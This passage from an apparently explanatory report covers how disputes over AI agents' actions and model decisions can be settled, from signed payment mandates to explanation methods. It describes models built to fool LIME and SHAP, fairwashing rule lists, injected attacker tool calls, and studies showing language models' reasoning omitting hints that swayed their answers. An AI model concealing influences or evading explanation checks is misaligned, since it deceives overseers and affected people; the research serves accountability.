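Zhao's proofs treat the authorisation server as independent because another team runs it. That is reasonable if the firm's auditors suspect the team behind the agent. But the firm controls all three logs, so if Alvarez is in dispute with the firm itself, Alvarez's lawyer will want a signature from Alvarez's own key or a copy of the server's log that an outsider holds. Zhao also assumes that an approval from a signed-in account came from its owner. A colleague could give that approval from an unlocked laptop, so the server should ask for a fingerprint or a security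 key when it issues an important grant.

An approval can also be genuine but come from somebody who had no right to give it, such as a junior employee who approves a payment that only a director may make. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that looks up an agent's authority in the same versioned record that an organisation keeps for its human delegates. The protocol then checks the request against per-transaction and cumulative limits before issuing a single-use credential.

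### Signed mandates for a purchase

A purchase is a harder test because the buyer, the merchant and the agent's provider may not trust each other. Suppose a buyer tells a shopping agent to get a certain pair of shoes if the price falls below $100. A week later, a pair the buyer doesn't recognise arrives, at $95. The buyer says the agent acted alone, the merchant says it filled a valid order, and the agent's provider says the buyer authorised the purchase.

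The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, deals with such disputes through mandates, signed statements of what an agent may buy and what it may pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a checkout mandate for the goods and a payment mandate for the money.

If the buyer is present, the merchant first signs the checkout, including its items and prices. A "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may operate, then shows the buyer both mandates and has them signed once the buyer consents. Each mandate contains a hash of the checkout, so nobody can later attach the buyer's approval to a different basket.

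A buyer who will be away approves "open" mandates in advance. These contain the agent's public key and constraints such as a budget, the allowed merchants and the acceptable items. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs "closed" mandates for that one checkout. The merchant must then use deterministic code to check that the purchase meets the constraints.

| Signature | Denial it can defeat | What it leaves open |
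|---|---|---|
| Merchant's, on the checkout | "We never offered those shoes at $95" | Whether the right shoes arrived |
| Buyer's, on closed mandates | "I never approved this purchase" | Whether the buyer read the screen |
| Buyer's, on open mandates | "I never let an agent buy shoes" | Whether the constraints expressed what the buyer wanted |
| Agent's, on closed mandates | "Our agent didn't choose this offer" | Why the agent chose it |
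| Merchant's, on the checkout receipt | "We never accepted the order" | Whether the merchant shipped it |
| Payment processor's, on the payment receipt | "The payment never went through" | Who should bear the loss |

In the shoe dispute, an arbitrator would compare the merchant's checkout with the open mandate. If the mandate didn't list these shoes, the merchant should have rejected the order. If it did, the buyer authorised the purchase, even if the agent misunderstood the request and listed the wrong shoes in the mandate before the buyer signed it.

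The table assumes that the buyer holds the buyer's key, but AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* also allows a "Trusted Agent Provider" model, in which the agent's provider signs for the buyer with its own key. The signature then proves only that the provider vouched for the buyer's consent. This helps the merchant, because the provider can't later deny having vouched. But the signature is hardly better evidence against the buyer than the confirmation for tx-23, since it comes from the party whose agent is in dispute.

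An agent might also use one approval twice. AP2 forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. But the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, and an attacker won't follow the rule. *Provable Authority* cites work by Lan and colleagues that adds enforced single use to AP2 to reduce failures when several requests run at the same time.

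AP2 doesn't specify how to resolve a dispute, how long the parties must keep the mandates or how to retrieve them. A merchant that deletes its copy after a month may have nothing to show an arbitrator, so the parties need to settle these terms by contract.

AP2 is still new. Google donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, in April 2026 (Nawrocki, 2026, *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). Version 0.2, released with the donation, added support for purchases made in the buyer's absence, and two FIDO working groups are continuing to develop the standard. Mastercard contributed a companion called Verifiable Intent. According to Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, AP2 standardises how people define and communicate consent, and Verifiable Intent standardises how others verify it as evidence. On 28 July 2026, Lumar, a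 software vendor that tracks such protocols, listed AP2 as being in early pilots and knew of no verified production use by a third party. Mandates have therefore probably had little testing in real disputes.

### NIST's work on agent identity

In February, NIST asked the public how to ensure non-repudiation for agents' actions and tie those actions back to human authorisation (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, 2026). The first stage of the project excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, so it does not cover disputes between strangers like the one over the shoes.

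Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, sets out ten principles that NIST published on 27 October. More than 600 responses informed them, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. As Biometric Update summarises the principles, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST concedes that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten.

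NIST plans a practice guide, but it is still some way off. In mid-November, the project page for NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still invited comments and listed even a draft project description as a future step. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies must now use instead of AI.) NIST (2026) did finalise guidance in September on protecting access tokens. This matters for attribution because someone with a stolen token may be able to act under a genuine grant.

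### What the approver understood

Neither a click nor a grant shows what Alvarez understood or intended. A grant for tx-23 would have proved that Alvarez approved sending a file with a certain hash to press@example.net, but Alvarez might still have mistaken the file for another document or not noticed the address. For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that human overseers be able to understand a system's limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it. Zhao points out that a log of confirmations is not evidence of that understanding or awareness.

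Frequent requests probably make this worse. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", where users grant permission without proper review, and cite research on alert fatigue among security staff. NIST's August post compares the problem to the fatigue people develop from repeated login confirmations. According to @IT, the post warns that approval can become a reflex and that relying heavily on it may weaken accountability and non-repudiation. These arguments rest on analogy and don't establish how often people approve an agent's requests without reading them. The mechanism is plausible, though, and operators can check their own logs for signs of it. Forty approvals in two minutes are good evidence that nobody read the attachments, but a long pause before a click doesn't prove that the user was reading.

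The alternative is to approve a defined batch. Under P-7, one grant may list several documents for one recipient, so Alvarez could check twenty files together and approve them once. The grant contains every hash, so the evidence is as exact as with twenty separate grants. Alvarez also considers one decision instead of being interrupted twenty times. NIST's post describes a similar "flight plan" that a person approves beforehand and that the agent may not depart from.

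Sometimes a person approves a batch of actions by approving a rule instead of a list, as with the open mandate for shoes under $100. The buyer approves the rule without seeing the purchase, so the record proves less about the purchase. The head of credit in the loan case also approves a rule, because her one decision to let the model refuse applicants covers thousands of refusals. Her approval should specify the hash of the model, the cut-off, the type of loan and any human check she requires. Otherwise, she can plausibly say that she approved something narrower.

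Approving actions one at a time still makes sense for rare and irreversible ones, such as deleting a live database. For routine work, approving a listed batch seems to be a better safeguard and better evidence, provided that a server outside the agent enforces the list.

### When agents delegate to other agents

An agent may pass part of its task to a second agent, which may pass part of that to a third. OAuth's token exchange extension can record such a chain. But Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, points out that recording a chain doesn't limit the permissions passed along it. The record may show that Alvarez authorised agent A and that A authorised agent B, but B may still hold every permission A had.

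Muruaga proposes that infrastructure outside the agents compute each agent's scope, *S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*). These are the resources it may use, the types of action it may take, the classes of data it may handle and the combinations of actions that it must not perform. When one agent delegates to another, the new scope is

*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

When agent A delegates a task to agent B, B keeps only the permissions that both agents' scopes contain, and it inherits every prohibition from either. If A may read folders 1 and 2, and B's role allows folders 2 and 3, then B may read only folder 2 when working for A. Prohibiting certain combinations of permissions matters because an agent allowed both to read confidential files and to email outsiders can leak a file without exceeding either permission.

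Muruaga tested this by inserting an attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, as if the model had already followed the attacker's instructions. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated attacks, the share of attempts that extracted data fell from 75–100% to zero. The agents also did 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points worse on their legitimate tasks, depending on the setting. The protection against forbidden combinations holds only if somebody has listed them all. The system also doesn't check the details of each tool call, such as whether the recipient is the one Alvarez approved, so an operator would need argument-bound grants as well.

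Delegation chains that cross company boundaries are further from a solution. South and colleagues suggest that the second agent restate the limits in its own system's terms, and that either the user or the first agent approve the restatement. If the first agent approves it, no person has seen the rule the second agent works under, and a user who denies having authorised the result has a good case. The current version of AP2 does not cover delegation between agents, and Zhao leaves responsibility across such chains to future work.

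Withdrawing permission is also complicated when several people share an agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that can withdraw a single link in a network of delegations. A shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent path of authorisation is still valid. That is sensible for, say, an accounting agent that serves two departments. But if one department withdraws its permission at noon and the agent makes a payment at one o'clock, the auditor needs a log that records which department's authority the agent used, as well as the agent's name.

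## Explaining the decisions of scoring models

Suppose the bank can prove that it refused the woman, which model scored her and who approved the arrangement. She can still say that the model marked her down for her postcode, and the bank can answer that it was her income. To support its answer, the bank can run explanation software on the model after the decision. The software gives a definite result, but that result depends on several choices that the bank normally makes beforehand.

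### How the methods work

A feature attribution divides a model's score among its inputs. LIME, one of the best-known ways to compute an attribution, fits a simple model to the complicated one in the area around a single applicant. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, describe the steps. For an applicant *x* and a model *f*:

1. Create a few hundred artificial applicants *z*ⱼ by making random changes to her details.
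2. Run the model on each of them to get *f*(*z*ⱼ).
3. Give each a weight πⱼ = exp(−*d*(*x*, *z*ⱼ)² / σ²), where *d* is the distance from *x*, so that those most like her count most. The bandwidth σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance.
4. Find the coefficients *w* that minimise Σⱼ πⱼ (*f*(*z*ⱼ) − *w* · *z*ⱼ)² + ‖*w*‖₁. The last term adds up the sizes of the coefficients, which pushes unimportant ones to zero.
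5. Report the largest coefficients and the inputs they belong to.

SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the model's *n* inputs, which form the set *N*. For any subset *S* of them, *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when only the inputs in *S* are known. In a common version, the software computes this by taking her values for the inputs in *S*, filling in the rest from each member of a reference group, and averaging the outputs. The value of input *i* is then

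φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum covers every subset *S* that doesn't contain *i*. The second bracket is the change in the output when *i* becomes known after the inputs in *S*. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those inputs come before *i*. A Shapley value is therefore the average change that an input makes over every order in which one could reveal the inputs. The values add up to the gap between her output and the group's average.

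A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the decision, such as "you would have received the loan if you had earned 4,000 more". The software looks for an applicant whom the model would have accepted and who is most similar to the rejected one. This is probably the most useful kind of explanation for someone who wants to apply again. But somebody has to define "most similar", for example by deciding whether moving to another postcode is a bigger change than earning 4,000 more.

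### One refusal with two main reasons

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose a model has only two inputs, postcode and income, and outputs the predicted chance of refusal. For this woman, it outputs 0.90. Reference group 1 is everyone who applied last year. Reference group 2 is the applicants who earn about as much as she does.

| Inputs known | Average output, group 1 | Average output, group 2 |
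|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Postcode only | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Income only | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Two inputs have only two possible orders, so each gets a weight of ½. Against group 1:

postcode = ½ × [(0.60 − 0.50) + (0.90 − 0.70)] = 0.15

income = ½ × [(0.70 − 0.50) + (0.90 − 0.60)] = 0.25

Against group 2:

postcode = ½ × [(0.85 − 0.70) + (0.90 − 0.72)] = 0.165

income = ½ × [(0.72 − 0.70) + (0.90 − 0.85)] = 0.035

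The bank can compare her with group 1 and report that income was the main reason, while her lawyer can compare her with group 2 and report that it was the postcode. Both calculations are correct. The first explains why the model rated her worse than applicants in general, and the second explains why it rated her worse than other people on her income. Income explains little of the second difference because she and the people in group 2 earn the same.

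A party to the dispute that chooses the reference group can therefore choose the main reason, but only within limits. The postcode gets a similar value in both calculations, and either one would refute a claim that the model ignored the postcode.

### Why the choice matters in a dispute

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as a team debugging its own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank defending its decision to refuse an applicant. The team wants the most informative explanation and can try several, while the bank has an incentive to give the one the applicant will find hardest to contest. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model generally has no unique true reason for a decision, so the bank can influence the explanation in several ways without making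 a false statement.

Whoever explains a decision can choose the explanation method. On a standard income dataset, four attribution methods gave markedly different results for the same person and model. Counterfactuals offer even more choice. In German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 inputs each, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for every individual. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with double the income, without mentioning that she would also have got it as a member of the favoured group.

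The bank can also influence explanations through its choice of model. On a diabetes dataset, two types of model agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each model. On German Credit, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another that had made the same decision. A bank with several equally accurate models could deploy the one whose explanations look best, and an outsider would struggle to show that this was the reason.

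The remaining choices are the reference group and the method's parameters, such as LIME's bandwidth. Bordt and colleagues built a toy example in which changing this group moved almost all of the attribution from one input to the other.

The model did one definite calculation, so some statements about it are true or false, for example that a different postcode would have raised the score above the cut-off. But the calculation doesn't provide a unique way to rank the inputs, which is enough to make "the main reason was income" a poor claim to rely on in a dispute. The argument may not need the stronger claim that no true reason exists.

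Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model herself. She also has to make choices, such as which applicants to compare, but she doesn't share the bank's interest in the result.

### Disagreement without bad faith

The bank's data scientists may face the same choice without intending to mislead anyone. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use explanation software. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One described a loan denial in which one method showed that a bankruptcy had counted towards the denial and another showed that it had counted against the denial.

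Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. Their simplest measure is the overlap between the *k* most important inputs according to methods A and B:

agreement = |top-*k*(A) ∩ top-*k*(B)| / *k*

Stricter measures also require the inputs to have the same rank or the same direction. On a model that sorts news stories by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. The methods also generally disagreed more on German Credit than on a dataset with seven inputs about criminal defendants. But LIME and SHAP agreed on about 95% of the most important regions in photographs.

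The paper also reports that 86% of practitioners (12 of the 14 who had met the problem and answered the question) either resolved disagreements by arbitrary rules of thumb or didn't know how to resolve them. The sample is small, but the answers suggest how a dispute might go. Some chose whichever method was easiest to implement or had the most recent paper. A bank's expert and the applicant's expert could prefer different methods and each defend their choice in good faith.

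One response is to train the model so that the explanation methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) does this and lets the developer adjust the amount of disagreement. This may be convenient for developers, but if the bank trains its model this way, the agreement is poor evidence for the bank, since the methods might all agree on a misleading answer.

### Fixing the method in advance

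A better response is for the bank to settle these choices before any dispute by registering the method, the software version, the parameters, the seed and a hash of the file containing the reference group. "Income was the main reason" can then become an auditable claim in Zhao's sense, such as "income had the largest Shapley value against reference file G", which an auditor with the model and the woman's input can check by recomputing the values. The seed matters because the software usually estimates Shapley values from a random sample. Computing them exactly took four averages in the example above, but would take 2²⁰, or about a million, for a model with 20 inputs.

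Agreeing on a reference group is much harder than doing the computation. If the bank chooses alone, it can try ten groups on last year's refusals and register the one for which the postcode least often appears as a reason. A regulator or a consumer body should therefore have a say. The bank also can't switch to a better method whenever one appears, or at least has to report results from both the old and new methods for a while.

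In the example, the parties could register both groups and report both results. The bank would then tell the woman that her income mattered most when she was compared with all applicants, and that her postcode mattered most when she was compared with people on similar incomes. This answer is less tidy, but she would learn more from it.

Once the bank has registered a method for explaining its model's decisions, it can no longer change its account of the reason for a decision after an applicant complains. The applicant can still argue that the method is designed to answer the wrong question. Fixing the method also does not help if somebody built the model to make that method produce false explanations.

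### Models built to mislead the software

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how to build such a model. Both methods run the model on artificial applicants, and these often don't look like real people. For instance, SHAP may combine one person's income with another person's age and job. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise the artificial cases and used it to switch between two models:

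*e*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) if *x* looks like a real case, and ψ(*x*) otherwise

Here *f* is the biased model that decides about real people, and ψ is a harmless model that runs only on the explanation software's queries. To make the test severe, the researchers made *f* depend only on race, while ψ used an input unrelated to race. For German Credit, *f* depended only on gender, and ψ used the size of loan payments relative to income. The table gives the results when ψ used a single input.

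| Dataset | Cases where LIME no longer ranked race or gender first | Cases where SHAP no longer did | Decisions that still matched *f* in the SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Crime in US communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The attack on LIME left every decision about a real case unchanged. The attack on SHAP changed up to a quarter of the decisions, because the detector misclassified some real cases as artificial. When ψ used two inputs, the success rate against SHAP fell to 67% and 71% on the two crime datasets. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the rule that Shapley values must add up to a fixed total, which tends to spread the credit over several inputs.

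The datasets were small and the models deliberately crude, so we can't infer much from the percentages about how often a real bank could get away with this. The experiments do show that a decision based entirely on race can still have a clean explanation. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this particular attack.

An examiner who can read the code might notice the switch between two models. She could also use a method the bank didn't expect, because models built to deceive LIME did not deceive SHAP. This conflicts with registering the method in advance, which would tell a dishonest bank which method to deceive. The bank could register one method for its letters to applicants, while the auditor keeps her own method secret until she runs it.

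### Explanations that make a model look fair

A company can also leave the model alone and publish a flattering imitation of it. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, define the practice in their title as promoting the false impression that a model respects some ethical value. Their software, LaundryML, looks for short lists of if-then rules that imitate an unfair model but appear fairer. It searches for lists that minimise

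(1 − β) · error + β · unfairness + λ*K*

Error is the share of cases where the rules and the model disagree, unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable outcomes, and *K* is the number of rules. The company sets β according to how fair it wants to look, and λ according to how short it wants the list to be. In the experiments, the software produced 50 candidates for each setting, and a dishonest company could choose whichever it preferred.

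On US census data, the original model, which predicted who earned more than $50,000, had an unfairness of 0.13. The best rule list agreed with it in 90.8% of cases but had an unfairness of 0.058. An auditing tool ranked being male as the second most influential input in the original model and the least influential in the rule list that imitated it. On reoffending data, the best rule list agreed with the original model in only 74.8% of cases, so an auditor who compared the two would quickly become suspicious.

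A single applicant is easier to mislead because she has only one decision to compare with the explanation. Aïvodji and colleagues selected 2,634 women whom the census model had placed in the lower income class and whose closest matches in the data showed unequal treatment of men and women. For each woman, LaundryML found a rule list that gave the same outcome and had zero unfairness among her matches.

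Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that rules used to fairwash a model's decisions about one group could also justify its later decisions about other people. Rules made for one model could even work for others. It had first seemed that a growing number of complainants might expose the fairwashing, because the rules fitted new people slightly less well. The paper concludes that fairwashing will be difficult to detect in practice.

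### Proving that the explanation came from the model

Yadav and colleagues take these attacks as their starting point and deal with one part of the problem. They point out that an applicant can't realistically check explanations for consistency, because she would need many decisions and explanations to compare. Their system, ExpProof, makes the bank prove that it computed the explanation properly:

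1. Before any applications arrive, the bank publishes a commitment to the model's weights. It also publishes or commits to the LIME parameters.
2. The applicant sends her details and a random number. The bank combines this number with a secret one that it committed to earlier, and the result determines the artificial applicants, so neither side can pick a convenient sample.
3. The bank returns the decision, the LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof that it ran LIME correctly on the committed model.
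4. The applicant checks the proof without seeing the weights.

To save time, the proof shows only that the reported coefficients are within a small margin of the best possible ones, rather than repeating the search for them.

In the tests, a proof took up to 1.5 minutes to make on a 64-processor server and 0.12 seconds to check, and was about 13 kilobytes long. At that speed, proofs for the bank's 412 refusals in March would take about ten hours. But the neural networks had only two layers of 16 units each, and a larger model would presumably take longer. Converting the networks to a number format that the proof software accepts reduced their accuracy by about 1%.

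Standard LIME also has a weakness that a proof can't fix. If the model refuses all the artificial applicants near the woman, a yes-or-no output doesn't vary, so the explanation is empty. Yadav and colleagues therefore tested a variant that first finds a nearby point with the opposite decision and explains the model there. Each proof for this variant took nearly five minutes.

ExpProof lets a bank disprove a rejected applicant's claim that it explained a different model from the one that refused her, or altered the explanation afterwards. It also stops the bank from doing either. But as Yadav and colleagues acknowledge, it can't stop a bank from training a model so that LIME produces innocent-looking explanations of its biased decisions. The proof would still be valid even though the explanation was misleading. Ruling this out also requires a proof about the training, which they leave to other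 research. Proving that LIME was run correctly also doesn't show that it was the right method to use.

### Using a model that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) proposes avoiding the problem by not using opaque models. Her main argument is that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that matched the model in every case and used the same calculation would be the model, so nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and people can't tell whether theirs is one of the wrong ones.

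Inaccurate explanations can harm the company too. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that imitated COMPAS and depended on race, then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks it is entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, the company faced an accusation based on a calculation that COMPAS did not make.

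Rudin compares COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, with a list of three rules that a learning algorithm found. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. On data from one Florida county, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can see which rule applied to him and whether the court has miscounted his offences. With 130 factors, such mistakes are more likely and harder to find. Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the forms will contain an error.

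Rudin argues that, contrary to a common assumption, readable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones for data in tables with meaningful columns. She also says she has never met a high-stakes application that needed an opaque model. This is one researcher's experience, but Krishna and colleagues' experiments happen to support it. On German Credit, their logistic regression, which is essentially a weighted sum of the inputs, was right 74% of the time, compared with 75% for a random forest, 70% for a neural network and 69% for boosted trees. The test included only 200 people, so these small gaps may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the opaque models were better. The case for readable models is weaker for photographs, where Rudin accepts that deep learning brought large gains.

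Readable models have other drawbacks. Someone who knows the business has to decide what form the rules may take, and finding the best short list of rules is computationally hard, although the algorithm solved the Florida case in under a minute. The provider also loses its trade secret and can hardly charge per prediction for a short list that anyone can copy. Rudin suggests requiring companies that introduce opaque models to report how accurate a readable one would be. The bank could demand the same figure from its provider before signing a contract.

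With a readable model and her recorded input, the woman can check the whole calculation, so the bank can't deny that her postcode counted if it did. But there may still be no single main reason for the decision. Suppose a scorecard leaves her 15 points short of a loan, and she lost 20 points for income and 20 for her postcode. She would have got the loan without either one of those losses. The bank may prefer to mention only her income, but she can see for herself that her postcode mattered as much, which she couldn't do with an opaque model.

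Reading a model also doesn't show whether an innocent-looking input stands in for a forbidden one. Slack and colleagues cite legal research showing that bias is hard to detect even in a completely transparent model, because inputs are correlated. Bordt and colleagues expected readable models to be harder to manipulate but knew of no research that had tested them against a dishonest operator. LaundryML found many rule lists that imitated the same model reasonably well. A bank could search in the same way for a scorecard that leaves out the postcode but keeps its effect.

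## Asking a language model for its reasons

A credit-scoring model outputs only a number, but a language model can also output a written explanation. Suppose the bank replaces its scoring model with a language model that reads the whole application, including the officer's notes, and recommends whether to lend. It recommends refusing the woman, citing her low income, but she still suspects that the reason was her postcode. The bank can now offer a fluent explanation in its defence, but that explanation comes from the same model whose recommendation she disputes.

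Evidence about the model's reason can come from three sources. The model may have written a chain of thought before it recommended a refusal. The bank can ask it for an explanation afterwards. An expert who has the weights can also measure the model's internal activity as it processes the application. In each case, the explanation needs to be faithful, meaning that it reports what caused the output. A plausible explanation may not be faithful. For example, the woman's income is low, so "low income" would look like a good reason whether or not it led to the recommendation.

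### Planting a cause to see whether the text mentions it

Researchers seldom know what caused a model's answer, so they add a known cause to the prompt and check whether the model's stated reasons include it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, credits Turpin and colleagues (2023) with introducing this method. They put misleading cues into prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the models didn't mention the cues in their chains of thought.

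*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) applied the method to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. The researchers inserted six types of hint into multiple-choice questions. According to Young's account, when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The chains that left out the hint were longer than the ones that acknowledged it, so length and detail don't show that an account is faithful.

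Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with public weights and 498 questions:

1. Ask the model a question with four options, and record its answer and its reasoning.
2. Choose a wrong option at random and ask again with a hint that points to it. One hint reports that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, and another that the model itself chose C in an earlier conversation.
3. Count the hint as influential only if the model switches to the hinted option.
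4. In those cases, have another language model judge whether the reasoning openly relies on the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. For the five hints that consisted of added text, it was

7,161 / 10,276 = 69.7%

The rate depended heavily on the model, and also on the judging method. The table shows half of the models. The second column gives the rates with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, and the third gives the rates from keyword matching followed by a vote of three other models.

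| Model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and vote |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the twelve models by one method and seventh by the other. DeepSeek-R1's rate is almost twice what Chen and colleagues reported. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible changes to the model. An expert witness who testifies that "this model's reasoning is 75% faithful" is therefore quoting a figure that applies only to one set of hints and one judge. Young also ran each question only once without a hint. A language model may give a different answer on a second run anyway, so some of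 the "influenced" answers may have changed by chance. In those cases, reasoning that left out the hint would have been accurate.

The differences between hints are probably more useful in a dispute than the overall rate. The reasoning acknowledged a hint based on unauthorised access to the answer key 79.4% of the time, but the professor's opinion only 53.9% and the model's own supposed earlier answer only 35.5%. The text is most likely to leave out influences like the last two, and a loan file is full of them, such as a note that the head of credit has doubts or a record of a previous refusal.

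Young also compared the chain of thought with the final answer that a user sees. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B's final answers never mentioned it. Young suggests that models suppress the information, although an answer to a multiple-choice question may be too short to include it. Either way, if the bank keeps the refusal letter but not the chain of thought, it loses the text more likely to contain the real reason.

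Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without them, by looking for contradictions in models' answers to standard test questions. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, answer yes again with the rivers reversed, and give a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length did better but were still not entirely faithful.

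### Whether an omission makes an explanation false

Many researchers treat the chain of thought as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which argued against this practice, estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought presented it as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

A reply, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), objects to the hint tests. A language model computes many things in parallel, so an explanation of a few sentences has to leave some of them out. One that omits the hint may therefore be incomplete rather than wrong. This seems right about the science. If both income and postcode lowered the woman's chances, a text that mentions only income is true but incomplete.

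The distinction doesn't help the bank much, though. The woman's complaint is about the factor that the model's text may have omitted, and the bank can't refute it with an incomplete explanation. The distinction matters more when somebody accuses the bank of lying, because the bank may have passed on the text in good faith.

### When the answer depends on the text

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, suggests treating a model's chain of thought as a scratchpad for tasks with many steps, rather than as a story about its reasoning. A scratchpad can leave out a lot and still show how somebody did a long calculation.

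*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines the idea more precisely. In faithful reasoning, the prompt *P* affects the answer *A* only through the chain of thought *C* (*P* → *C* → *A*). In unfaithful reasoning, the prompt also affects the answer directly (*P* → *A*). The chain is sufficient if it determines the answer and necessary if changing it changes the answer. A chain can be sufficient but not necessary, in which case it agrees with the answer but doesn't cause it. A necessary chain can still omit something in the prompt that affected the answer.

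An expert could test whether the stated reason was necessary for the refusal in the loan case by editing the chain of thought to say the woman's income is adequate and letting the model continue from there. If the model still recommends refusal, its recommendation probably didn't depend on the sentence about income. If the recommendation changes, that sentence mattered, but the postcode may have mattered too.

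Recent tests suggest that the text is more informative when the model needs it. Dhoot, in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), compared simple hints, which give the answer away, with hints that the model has to work out. One hint of the second kind numbers the letters from A = 0 and gives the answer as letter (X + D) mod 4. With X = 23 and D = 3, the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the answer is C. The study tested 11 models from six families on 60 science questions that each model could usually answer correctly without help.

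With simple hints, every model followed the hint without mentioning it more often than it would have picked that option by chance. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With hints that required calculation, the excess was at most 5 points, and models that followed such a hint generally wrote out the calculation. This extends an earlier result by Emmons and colleagues for Google's Gemini models.

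Dhoot notes that the experiment can't show whether the models ignored the harder hints because they couldn't solve them or because they were less inclined to follow them. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could also multiply large numbers without a chain of thought, while most of the others couldn't. Even when models could solve a hint without a chain of thought, they usually wrote out their reasoning, and the rate of unmentioned hints stayed below 30%. This is encouraging, but the habit appears to come from training, and a later version of the model may not have it.

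A model's chain of thought is more useful in some disputes than in others. If an agent reconciled 200 invoices and paid the wrong supplier, its chain of thought may well show where the calculation went wrong. But a model can use a simple cue such as a postcode without writing anything down, so the text is least dependable for the kind of influence that discrimination claims are usually about.

Customers also can't easily look up how faithful a current model's reasoning is. Davies and Bearman's *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some results but measure different things, and Google DeepMind doesn't report them systematically. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the reasoning of its new GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than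 that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The text may also be hard to read. Davies and Bearman note that in one incident report, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' original reasoning. These help readers, but in a dispute the other side will want the original reasoning, because the interpretations are the company's own account of the evidence.

### Explanations requested afterwards

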